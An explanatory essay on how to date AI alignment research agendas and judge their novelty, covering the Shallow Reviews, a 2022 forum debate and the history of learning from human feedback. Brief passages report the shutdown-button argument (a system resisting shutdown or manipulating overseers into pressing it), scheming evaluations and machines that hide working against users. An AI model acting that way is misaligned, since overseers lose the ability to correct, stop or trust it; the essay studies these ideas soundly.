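# How to date an AI alignment research agenda and judge whether it is new

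## What is an alignment agenda, and why ask when it began?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits what some chosen party values. That party could be one user, an organisation or all of humanity.

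Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, illustrate the difficulty with an image classifier trained on pictures in which every lion stands in a desert and every husky in snow. The classifier could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds, because both rules fit the training pictures perfectly. Only a new kind of picture, such as a husky on sand, would show which rule it had learned. Alignment researchers worry about the same ambiguity in the goals of far more capable systems, where a mistake in a new situation might do serious harm.

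An agenda is a line of research with a shared problem, method or group of people, and it usually spans many papers and organisations. Scalable oversight has a shared problem, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. In 2022 DeepMind was working on it partly through debate between AI systems, OpenAI through human ratings of a model's answers, and the non-profit Ought by supervising the steps a model takes rather than its results. Mechanistic interpretability has a shared method, which is to break a neural network into small subgraphs, called circuits, and try to work out what each one computes. Work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is based at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and has a single central idea, a game in which a machine and a person both try to maximise the person's reward. Only the person knows what that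 reward is, so the machine has a reason to defer to them.

### Where the field publishes

Burden and colleagues divide the field's history into three eras. Until about 2000 the work was speculation. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, began to study advanced AI with tools from decision theory. Much of the discussion took place in online communities that formed in the same years. The third era began shortly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The book and the success of deep learning attracted researchers and money, and the field came to include experiments as well as theory.

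People still work out alignment ideas online. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum carry posts that range from half-formed ideas to full research reports, and readers respond in the comments. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, operates the first two. No referee has to approve a post before it appears. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The Field of AI Alignment* counted this as an advantage, because people can share their thinking before they have anything a journal would publish and get at least a few others to engage with it.

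Full papers usually appear first on arXiv, a public archive that keeps and dates each version. Many then go to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, which review them and publish them months later. AI companies also publish reports on their own websites, and these may never go through peer review. Company reports matter more than they used to because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, the technology industry now develops most of the important components of leading language models.

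An idea can have several dates, or no public date for a while. In 2022 the company Conjecture had a written policy on ideas that might help others build more powerful AI, and Larsen wrote that Anthropic should also publish less of its interpretability research. A public date therefore shows at most that somebody had the idea by then.

### The 2022 exchange

In 2022 several people on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether the field was still producing new agendas. The discussion began with a proposal to recruit thousands more alignment researchers. By the proposal's estimate, about 150 people then worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier.

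One participant doubted that more people would help, and said that promising new agendas had become much rarer over the previous five years. Another replied that the opposite was true, at least in technical alignment, which was seeing a "Cambrian explosion" of research groups and agendas. The sceptic agreed that there were many new groups but saw "basically no new agendas", since nearly everything on a current list was at least five years old, though some of it had "morphed". Most of the new work, the sceptic said, was either an attempt to solve near-term problems in the hope of learning something about long-term ones, or part of a large and varied body of research on making models transparent. The sceptic saw good reasons for doing such work but doubted that it would do much to reduce existential risk.

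Of the seventeen entries with a starting date in Larsen and Lifland's overview, ten clearly began after 1 January 2019, nine of them in 2021 or 2022. But these are the dates when people founded organisations or launched projects. A new organisation can take up an old idea, so the dates don't refute the sceptic's main claim.

The participants offered several explanations for a shortage of new agendas:

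- Norms of intellectual humility, together with a belief that newcomers need close mentoring, may lead them to defer to established researchers.
- The first people in a field may be unusually talented. The participant who suggested this also saw a case for the reverse, since a field that looks strange in its early days may fail to attract the most able.
- Alignment is hard, and joining an existing agenda is easier than inventing one. The earliest researchers had nothing to join.
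- Large communities push their members towards conformity. The sceptic compared the response to Covid-19, when far more countries and researchers could have experimented than in any earlier pandemic and most governments nevertheless adopted similar policies.

They also argued about conformity. A defender of growth pointed out that ten thousand researchers could work in hundreds of small organisations, each with its own circle, and compared this to the way more start-ups tend to produce more innovation. The sceptic answered that most people who enter alignment want structure, guidance and a community, so they coordinate even across organisations. Start-ups can also use money as a rough measure of success, whereas alignment has no measure so simple. The main question is whether a growing field behaves like many independent groups or like one large one, and nobody in the exchange had evidence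 on that from alignment itself. The pandemic comparison is weak support, because a regulator who departs from the consensus risks public blame that a researcher choosing a topic seldom faces. Funders and mentors may still exert a milder pressure to conform.

Another suggestion was that the shortage reflected the observers' pessimism. People who have come to think alignment nearly impossible will find every new agenda unpromising, however many there are. This could explain the sceptic's opening remark, that there were fewer *promising* agendas, but not the stronger claim that followed, that there were no new ones. The discussion had mixed judgements of quality with judgements of novelty. The participants were also explaining a shortage they had not established, since nobody had gone through the list and dated its entries.

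The question has persisted as the field has grown. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* puts the number of alignment researchers at 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities. In the discussion under *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, one participant estimated that a few hundred people were doing "direct alignment work" and said that incremental improvements had attracted much more investment than methods meant to keep working however capable AI becomes. That resembles the sceptic's description of 2022. But incremental work can start a new agenda and an ambitious method can be old, so this pattern doesn't settle whether an agenda is new.

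Knowing when agendas began can help funders decide whether to pay for more researchers. If a roughly thirtyfold increase in researchers over ten years produced hardly any new agendas, a funder who wants new ideas will probably have to do something other than pay for more people. The case for adding researchers is stronger if the increase produced many.

### Five years old, or older than 2019

An agenda described as "five years old" in 2022 had begun by 2017. This is a rolling cutoff that moves forward with the calendar, so every agenda eventually reaches that age. A fixed cutoff, such as 1 January 2019, sorts the same agendas differently, as four imaginary starting dates show.

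| Agenda began in | Five years old in September 2022? | Five years old in December 2026? | Begun before 1 January 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| June 2018 | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 2020 | No | Yes | No |
| June 2022 | No | No | No |

The rules agree completely only on 1 January 2024, when an agenda begun on 1 January 2019 turned five. The fixed cutoff counts more agendas as old before that day, and the rolling age counts more as old after it. An agenda from mid-2018 would have been a counterexample to the sceptic in 2022, even though it is old under the 2019 cutoff. Someone who repeats the sceptic's sentence in December 2026 is making a much weaker claim, because an agenda from 2021 now satisfies it.

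A rolling age suits questions about pace, such as how much the field has come up with lately. The fixed date suits questions about origins, because AI changed around that time. A language model is a system trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and with GPT-3 it became clear that one such model could do arithmetic, summarise, answer questions and write essays when a user described the task. Burden and colleagues treat these models as the first to approach truly general-purpose systems. An agenda from before 2019 began before large language models became the main object of study.

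Many of those people had a different kind of machine in mind. For example, Nate Soares and colleagues studied corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its overseers correct or stop it. They imagined a system that maximises a numerical utility and has a shutdown button, and asked how much utility the designer should assign to letting someone press it. If the number is too low, the system resists shutdown. If it is too high, the system tries to make its overseers press the button. If the designer balances the numbers so that the system is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This argument applies exactly to a utility maximiser, but a language model comes out of training with no such number for a designer to set. Anyone who applies the argument to a language model therefore has to show that something in the model plays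 the same role.

Larsen and Lifland raised a similar doubt about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Larsen thought the agenda might make sense if advanced AI came from something other than deep learning, but Larsen was about 95 per cent confident, and Lifland more than 80 per cent, that deep learning would get there. Larsen argued that the hard part with a deep-learning system is getting it to try to maximise the person's reward at all, which the agenda takes for granted. Knowing an agenda's early date helps a reader see which assumptions to check, though the date itself does not count against the agenda.

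Agendas that began before 2019 predate the field's turn to language models, but so do some that began later. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, a 2026 survey of progress, takes mid-2022 as its baseline, just before most people in the field began to think about aligning language models in particular. That is somewhat late for the companies, since Anthropic had already trained a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Even so, three years or more passed between the 2019 cutoff and most of the field's turn to language models, and people started agendas in that time with other systems in mind. Steven Byrnes's group, which dates from March 2021, asks how to align an AI whose learning algorithms resemble those of the human brain. Its agenda is correctly counted as post-2019, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that language models inspired it.

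### What any count has to settle

How many agendas are older than 2019 depends on the choice of unit, meaning what counts as one agenda. The sceptic of 2022 spoke of transparency research as a single body of work. Someone who divided it by method might find several agendas, some of them recent, and would get a different total from the same papers.

Each unit then needs a starting event. Candidates include the first statement (the earliest public text that proposes the idea as a way to align AI), the first full paper, and the first team with its own staff or money. These events can be years apart. Larsen and Lifland's entry for the Future of Humanity Institute gives two dates, 2005 for the institute and 2021 for its group on the incentives of AI agents, which fall on opposite sides of the 2019 line.

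Whether an agenda is new also depends on what counts as prior art, the earlier public work it is compared against. If any text that contains the central idea counts, whatever its field or purpose, an agenda's origin can be very old. Burden and colleagues find the fear behind alignment in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, and describe the alignment problem as a refinement of such concerns for modern technology. By that standard, the whole field dates from the nineteenth century. If only work that proposes a way of aligning AI counts as prior art, far more will count as new.

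The word "morphed" points to the remaining choice, the limit of refinement, which is how much an agenda can change and still be the same agenda. The sceptic set a generous limit and counted eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a model to report what it knows) as a different take on scalable oversight. A reader with a stricter limit could accept every date the sceptic had in mind and still conclude that some agendas on the list were new.

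## What counts as one agenda?

A year after the sceptic of 2022 saw "basically no new agendas", Gavin, a researcher at Arb Research, introduced a list of current AI safety work by writing that the live agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years. Gavin substantially qualified this in a footnote, saying the turnover was total unless one uses categories as broad as "vague stuff" such as ontology identification, the problem of working out how an AI system represents the world.

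The two claims are largely compatible. The sceptic was grouping work broadly when treating eliciting latent knowledge as a take on scalable oversight, while Gavin was looking at particular projects. Even at that level, "completely" is too strong, since Gavin's own list has people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI "still looking at reward learning", and Larsen and Lifland date that centre to 2016. But most of the disagreement comes from how broadly each of them defines an agenda. Anyone who wants to count agendas needs a way to divide the field, usually taken from an existing list, and these lists divide it differently.

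### Topics and organisations

Rohin Shah's review of alignment work from 2019, with some from 2018, is organised by topic. The short version has fourteen headings, including value learning, robustness, oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) and field building. Shah left out the names of authors and organisations so that readers could judge the arguments without relying on reputation. Shah wrote that safety work is hard to cluster, and thought of the articles as a graph with links between related pieces, which had to be put in some order for readers. One heading covers both debate and iterated amplification, a method that alternates between using a model to help answer harder questions and training a faster model on the answers. Another reviewer could easily have treated these as two topics. Interpretability has its own heading but hardly any coverage, because Shah had not been following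 it.

Most of the 24 rows in Larsen and Lifland's 2022 table are named after an organisation or a person. The row for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a founding date of about 2005. Larsen describes five separate directions under the institute's name, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of imprecise probability for agents that cannot hold a complete model of themselves and their world. Dating the agendas by row would give Kosoy's theory the institute's founding date. Gavin's list gives Kosoy's work its own entry, the Learning-Theoretic Agenda. Larsen was aware of the difficulty and wrote that no single agenda describes DeepMind's alignment team well.

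### The Shallow Reviews

Gavin's list was the first of three Shallow Reviews, which Arb Research has published for 2023, 2024 and 2025. They are the only lists discussed here that use the agenda as their unit.

In 2023 an agenda needed only to have come to Gavin's attention and to have at least one person recently working on it. Gavin and colleagues did not distinguish between large laboratories, lone researchers and loose networks of people doing similar things. Some entries therefore describe a single researcher's project, while an estimated 1,000 people worked on "prosaic alignment", which means nudging a language model towards better behaviour by training on its output. Gavin called prosaic alignment "not really an agenda" but listed it. Laboratories that pursue many different lines of research went into a separate section because they did not fit a list arranged by topic.

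The 2024 team kept the same unit but called it odd. They acknowledged that it leaves out exploratory work, since people who are still exploring seldom write a manifesto. They spent about an hour on each entry and chose what to include largely by intuition. Steven Byrnes commented that the new edition had left out his work, which had an entry in 2023, and the team put it back.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is by far the most complete of the three. It still seems to be the latest edition as of early December 2026, and the team has talked of replacing the annual review with a continuously updated one. A newer list, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out in July and divides research by what needs doing, with headings such as system evaluations and loss-of-control risk assessment.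 These headings are useful for planning, but they help little in dating agendas, because an old agenda and a new one can serve the same priority.

### How Arb Research made the 2025 list

Arb Research used much the same idea of an agenda for the 2025 review. Similar methods, similar aims "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold an agenda together, and its relation to papers and organisations is "messy" and "many-to-many". The team gives two extreme examples. Anthropic's work on circuits is very coherent, while "iterative alignment", the team's current name for prosaic alignment, has no leader, and its participants may not think of themselves as sharing an agenda.

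Any one of the three ties is enough, and different ties can group the same work differently. In 2023 Gavin had one entry for the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It covered eliciting latent knowledge, attempts to formalise heuristic arguments about what a neural network will do, and ways of noticing when a model reaches an answer by an abnormal internal route. In 2025 the first of these falls under "extracting latent knowledge", in the interpretability part of the review, while the other two share an entry called "heuristic explanations" in the theory part. The review had switched from grouping this work by team to grouping it by type of solution. Arb Research describes this as a general change, and says that the 2025 agendas are "less charisma-based" than before. The sceptic filed latent knowledge under scalable oversight. Neither edition does, though Gavin admitted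 that scalable oversight is hard to separate from the more ambitious kinds of interpretability.

The many-to-many relation also complicates measuring agendas by their papers. Arb Research lists *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, under OpenAI, under evaluations for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) and under red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses). Adding up the papers in each agenda would count this paper at least twice. The red-teaming entry also lists *Agentic Misalignment* twice by mistake, with slightly different capitalization.

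To find the papers, the team collected:

- every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all the papers of about 120 safety researchers
- every post on the Alignment Forum, and every LessWrong post filed under AI
- links from several people's regular round-ups, a year of Twitter, and some conference and workshop pages.

This produced more than 3,000 candidates for the year to 30 November 2025. A language model filtered them and provisionally assigned them to agendas, but it systematically missed things, so the team checked and reclassified the filtered links by hand. They spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas, then asked ten friends and fifty researchers to look over the draft. Some mistakes still got through. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work has an entry, reported that the entry listed three of its outputs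 under invented titles, though with correct links, and included a critique that did not exist.

The finished review has about 800 links, against about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. On the review's *Methodology* page, Arb Research explains the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." The same page gives the field's growth as around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the jump to 800 probably came from looking harder. The increase in links is therefore a poor measure of how much the research grew.

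The team also asked an AI system to revise the classification by working up from the papers, and tried automatic clustering, but neither worked well. This is only weak evidence that agendas lack natural boundaries, because a better tool might find some, and the team is considering more advanced methods. But Shah had trouble clustering a smaller and earlier body of work by hand. For now, the boundaries in the Shallow Reviews are the judgement of a few people who describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all the work they cover.

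Those people redraw the boundaries every year. In 2025 they replaced the main division between "understanding" models and "controlling" them with one between white-box work, which looks inside a model, and black-box work, which deals with its behaviour. That change moved entries around without changing their number. They also split and merged agendas while writing, and warned that the classification is specific to its year and will need to change again. Several headings were new, including one for model specifications, the written rules that developers want a model to follow. That heading covers older work, including constitutional AI, in which a model learns from criticism based on written principles. Gavin had listed constitutional AI under prosaic alignment two years earlier.

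Two other choices limit what the list can contain. Arb Research uses only public information, mostly papers and blog posts, and leaves out private documents and chat servers, so an agenda that people have discussed only in private has no entry. The team says it mostly captures work "you can write a paper on already". The team also puts agendas without public output in the past year at the bottom of the review, and those known to be inactive in a "Graveyard", so the main list leans towards agendas that are active now. The 2025 Graveyard has just two items, one of which is half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR.

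### One line of work, counted three times

Activation engineering shows how much the choice of entries can matter. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In activation engineering, researchers change those numbers while the model is running, for example to make its answers more honest, without changing the trained model itself.

In 2023 Gavin listed activation engineering in two clusters, despite having said that the review mapped each piece of work to one. It appeared under interpretability as a way to test theories about what goes on inside a model, and under model edits as a way to improve a model's behaviour. The staff estimates were about 15 people for one entry and about 20 for the other, but the entries had some of the same names and an identical list of outputs.

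The 2024 and 2025 editions each had one entry, but the 2025 text still shows where the old entries were combined. Arb Research gives the purpose of activation engineering as testing theories of interpretability, then writes "Or:" and gives the purpose from the second of the old entries, which was to add another layer of defence on top of ordinary training.

The outputs that Gavin listed came from 2022 and 2023. If activation engineering started in those years, it adds two new agendas to a count based on the 2023 review but only one to a count based on either later review, even though nobody abandoned anything in between. A reader could also count two in the 2025 review, which has a separate entry called "Inference-time: Steering" for manipulating a model's representations "without touching weights" (the numbers that training sets). However, the first output listed there is *Steering Language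 Models with Weight Arithmetic*, whose title suggests that it does change weights.

Other lines of work moved too. Prosaic alignment was a single entry in 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 its parts were in four places: the training that produces a base model, the training that follows, specifications and constitutions, and synthetic data, including one AI system's judgements of another's answers. These entries contain new papers, but Gavin's single entry had already listed constitutional AI and learning from AI feedback. It also included a reference to Tomek Korbak, whose work the 2025 team cites under the first of the four.

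| Line of work | Entries in 2023 | Entries in 2024 | Entries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation engineering | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Prosaic alignment | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The third row may also reflect a change in the research. Open Agency Architecture (David Dalrymple's plan) and provably safe systems (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's) both rely on mathematical proof that an AI system's actions stay within set limits. Gavin gave them separate entries and hoped they would merge. Later editions have one entry, guaranteed safe AI, which in 2025 names all three researchers. A reader cannot tell from the list alone whether the researchers had started working together or the editors had stopped listing their plans separately.

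### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a list has ten old agendas, from before 2019, and ten new ones, from after. If an editor splits one old agenda into four and each part keeps the original date, the old share rises from 50 to 57 per cent (13 of 23). If the editor instead splits a new agenda into four, the old share falls to 43 per cent (10 of 23). In general, if a list has *O* old and *N* new agendas, splitting one old agenda into *k* makes the old share (*O* + *k* − 1) / (*O* + *N* + *k* − 1).

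This assumes that every part is as old as the whole agenda, but some parts may be newer. Prosaic alignment might date from before 2019 because of its earliest method, while some of its other methods came later. If only one of the four parts is old when dated separately, the split keeps the number of old agendas at ten and adds three new ones. The old share is then 43 per cent instead of 57, even though the same agenda is split into the same number of parts.

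Merging works in the opposite direction. If an agenda starts when its earliest part starts, then

start of the whole = min(start of part 1, start of part 2, …, start of part *k*).

A merged agenda counts as old if any part of it is old, so merging can reduce the number of new agendas but never increase it. Broader categories therefore favour the sceptic, and if they are broad enough, every agenda is part of an old one. This is also why Gavin could no longer claim total turnover after the step to "ontology identification".

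### Coarse units and fine ones

Coarse units, defined by the problem being studied, are useful for tracing ideas over time. A problem such as scalable oversight can last for decades, even as researchers change jobs and techniques go out of fashion. Coarse units suit someone asking whether the field has produced a fundamentally new idea, because a new technique is often another attempt at a problem that people already understood.

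Counting agendas by the problem they address can hide a real difference between two attempts. Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation both address supervision, but debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, while weak-to-strong generalisation relies on a strong model learning more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. Either could fail while the other worked. Someone who counted only the shared problem would have to conclude that the later idea was not new.

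Coarse units do not remove the overlaps either. On the review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research also sorts its agendas by the problem they might help to solve, using a list that Dalrymple published in 2023. It puts 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility. If each problem counted as one agenda, those 24 would become one. But guaranteed safe AI appears under five problems, so somebody would still have to decide where it belongs.

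Narrowly defined agendas correspond to projects that a student can join and a funder can pay for, and they leave papers and job titles that a historian can date. In inoculation prompting, for example, researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to be bad in general. This work has its own entry in 2025, with four outputs, but it would not be listed separately if the unit were a topic as broad as "robustness".

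The weakness of fine units is that their size depends partly on how busy an area is. In 2023 and 2024 there was one entry for capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In 2025 there were eleven entries for various kinds of evaluation, not counting red-teaming, and Arb Research gave them a top-level section because the area had become "so massive". The work had certainly grown, but Gavin's single entry had already included work on autonomy and tests for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Both now have their own entries. The section's page on the website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, shows that the division is still uneven. The entry for self-replication evaluations has three papers, while the one for red-teaming has 57, enough for nineteen entries of that size.

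The sceptic asked about new ideas, so it is better to start with small units, date each one, and only then group them by idea. Grouping first hides the dates of the parts. If the parts stay visible, a reader who disagrees with a merger can undo it. Agendas from before and after 2019 also have to be divided equally finely. The fivefold increase from Shah's fourteen headings to Arb Research's 70 agendas about six years later is not a reliable measure of growth, because debate and iterated amplification shared one of the fourteen headings, while evaluations alone take up twelve of the 70 agendas.

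## Which event marks the start: a post, a paper or a funded team?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will like. A historian could date the method to 2008, 2014, 2017 or 2019, because an event in each of those years could reasonably count as the start.

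### Four candidate dates

The *first precursor* is the earliest written work containing an agenda's central idea, whatever its field or purpose. Its date shows when the idea became available for others to use. Anyone asking whether alignment researchers invent new methods needs this date, because a proposal to use an existing method for safety changes the method's purpose but not the method. Deciding how far back to look is hard. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumptions behind the method to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider how probable a good or bad outcome is as well as how good or bad. It traces the assumption that people have preferences at all to Aristotle. The paper explains where the assumptions came from and does not propose 1662 as a starting date, but a historian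 who defined the central idea loosely enough could choose it.

The *first statement* is the earliest public text, including forum posts, that proposes the idea as a way to align AI. It marks when somebody connected the idea with the problem. This is closest to what the sceptic of 2022 was asking, and making the connection can be the hard part when the idea comes from a distant field. But a statement takes very little effort to make. A community that publishes its half-formed thoughts will eventually have an early statement of almost every idea, and a vague paragraph looks much more like a proposal to a reader who knows how the idea later developed.

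The *first paper* is the earliest full paper on the agenda, and its date marks when there was evidence that others could cite and check. A paper has named authors and a stable text, and it usually gives enough detail for another researcher to try the method. However, its date depends on publishing habits. If two groups had the same idea on the same day, the one that writes for conferences could appear to have started years before the one that writes forum posts. Some agendas never produce a full paper, so they would have no date by this measure.

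The *first team* is the earliest group with staff or money dedicated to the agenda, so it marks when labour was committed. This is arguably the real start, because an agenda needs somebody doing the research. It is also the date that a funder can influence most directly. But organisations seldom match agendas. A team can be older than its current agenda, and one person can work on an idea for years without a salary. Staff counts don't solve this, because the technical organisations in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* work on several areas, including alignment, security, interpretability and evaluations. A rise in their total staff doesn't show when work on any one of them began.

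Three of these dates have a fixed order. A statement contains the central idea, so it can't be older than the first precursor. A full paper on an alignment agenda also proposes or develops the idea as a way to align AI, so it can't be older than the first statement:

first precursor ≤ first statement ≤ first paper.

One text can fill two or all three of these places. The first funded team can come at any point in the order, because an organisation may hire people to look for an idea or find money for one already published.

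### Learning from human feedback, 2008 to 2022

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, August 2008) described how people without technical training could teach a program to play Tetris by giving it positive or negative signals as they watched. The program fitted a linear model to predict the trainer's signal from how each move changed the board, then chose the move with the highest prediction. Most reinforcement learning systems try to maximise total reward over time, but this one maximised only the next predicted signal, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered each move's long-term effects. For that reason they did not regard their algorithm as reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

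By its third game the program cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best of the other learning programs listed cleared five. Some of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the advantage of human training was faster learning.

Knox and Stone knew they were not the first to train a machine with human rewards. Others had trained robot dogs with a clicker, as people train real ones, and a program called Cobot had learned from the reactions of users in an online text world. Cobot used people's rewards directly, while Knox and Stone added an explicit model of the trainer so their program could continue after the trainer had left.

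*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) replaced the trainer's signals with rankings. A robot demonstrated a behaviour, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The robot used the rankings to estimate how much the expert would like other behaviours, then searched for a promising one to demonstrate next. Akrour and colleagues wanted to program swarms of small robots. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and someone who knows what the whole swarm should achieve often doesn't know what each robot should do. With rankings, the expert only had to recognise which of two attempts was better. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng and colleagues, 2011) presented another way of learning from preferences at the same conference, so at least two papers with the same date made the move to preferences.

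None of these researchers presented their work as a response to the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, did so in a December 2014 essay. It described an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In one version, the agent learns to predict the ratings from examples, which is very close to how the Tetris program chose its moves. Christiano proposed it because most thinking about AI safety concerned machines with goals of their own. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the fact, whereas one that sought approval for each action would more likely just do its job badly.

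The idea reached modern neural networks in June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network called a reward model assigned a number to every step in a clip, and the researchers adjusted the network until its numbers predicted people's choices. If the numbers in two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

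*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. Meanwhile, a second network learned to maximise this predicted reward through ordinary reinforcement learning, and people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour.

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that "this basic approach has been considered previously" and named Akrour's later papers as the closest match. They described their main contribution as making it work with deep reinforcement learning. Akrour's robots had four degrees of freedom, while some of the new ones had dozens. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of their time. The use of short clips resembled a 2012 method, which its inventors had tested only with simulated human answers. Unlike the robotics papers,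 the 2017 paper cited worries about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems as a reason for the work.

In November 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed reward models as a research direction for getting AI agents to behave as their users intend. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick regard this as the origin of the work on language models, which Lambert and colleagues follow through several steps:

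- In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices among four possible continuations of a text, and used it to train a language model.
- In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries and asked people to compare two at a time.
- In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general questions, mainly by using a larger model and more human data. Yuntao Bai and colleagues used it that year to train a general chat assistant.

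The move to language also meant that people were judging which of two answers is better, a question on which they can reasonably disagree, whereas whether a robot has landed on its feet is a matter of fact. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts a new period in 2019, when the method was used on language models, and another in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

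### Filling in the dates

Suppose the central idea is to learn a model of people's judgements and then choose behaviour that scores highly under the model. The four dates are as follows.

| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | August 2008 | Knox and Stone's Tetris program | Early 2000s to 2011 |
| First statement | December 2014 | Christiano's essay on approval | August 2008 to June 2017 |
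| First paper | June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 |
| First team | By June 2017 | The same paper's list of authors | December 2015 to June 2017 |

The precursor has a range of possible dates because the central idea can be defined in different ways. If any training by human reward is enough, the clicker-trained robot dogs and Cobot qualify. If people have to compare behaviours instead of scoring them, the Tetris program doesn't qualify and the date moves to 2011.

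The statement could even be dated to the precursor, in which Knox and Stone wrote that behaviour is correct only if the trainer thinks so, and that the right behaviour for a machine that serves people may depend on a particular person's preferences. That comes close to the definition of alignment. December 2014 is still the better date, because Knox and Stone were looking for an easier way to teach a machine and didn't present their method as protection against a machine with the wrong aims. A stricter reader could choose June 2017, when a text proposed the full combination of comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

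The evidence for the team is the weakest. The author list shows that two companies employed people who did the work, but not that either had a group dedicated to it. OpenAI announced its existence in December 2015, so a joint project with OpenAI staff probably began after that.

Every date in the table is earlier than 2019, so for the sceptic's purposes this agenda is old whichever event marks the start. The answer changes if human feedback for language models is treated as a separate agenda. Its first paper would then be Ziegler's, from September 2019, although someone could have stated the idea earlier.

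### Oxygen and patents

Historians of science have had the same difficulty with discoveries. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn asked who discovered oxygen, and when. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists then believed was released when things burned. Antoine Lavoisier at first thought the gas was air in an unusually pure form, but by 1777 he had recognised it as a separate gas that makes up part of the atmosphere. Carl Wilhelm Scheele had produced it before either of them but published later.

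Kuhn argued that discovering something means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and that this takes time. He placed the discovery of oxygen between 1774 and 1777, but thought any attempt to name the day or a single discoverer would be arbitrary. Even Lavoisier continued to believe that oxygen was the source of all acidity, an idea chemists did not give up until after 1810. Kuhn allowed that some discoveries have a clearer date, especially when scientists already knew from theory what to look for.

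Learning from human feedback has a similar history. Knox and Stone had a working system in 2008, but they did not intend it as a way to control advanced AI. Christiano had that purpose in mind in 2014, before he had a working system, and the 2017 paper described a working system built for it. Kuhn's argument supports recording a range, here 2008 to 2017, and a range is often enough. This one ends before 2019, so a reader can decide whether the agenda is old without choosing a single year.

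Unlike a training method, oxygen existed before anyone looked for it, so patent law, which deals with inventions, may be a better guide. Until March 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, so its courts needed rules for dating inventions. They distinguished conception from reduction to practice. Conception is the formation of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Reduction to practice usually means building the invention and showing that it works for its intended purpose, although filing a sufficiently detailed patent application also counts. The first to reduce an invention to practice generally won, but someone who had conceived it earlier could win if they had worked on it diligently. The courts required evidence to corroborate an inventor's account.

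Christiano's 2014 essay probably falls short of conception in this sense. It left many details open and described the rest as illustrative at best, so an engineer would have needed to do much more research to build the system. The 2017 paper easily meets the standard. The date of reduction to practice depends on what the invention is for. If it is for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, that happened by June 2017. If it is for producing a language model that answers general questions helpfully, 2022 is a better date. Nobody has yet reduced to practice a way to keep systems far more capable than people working toward their users' aims.

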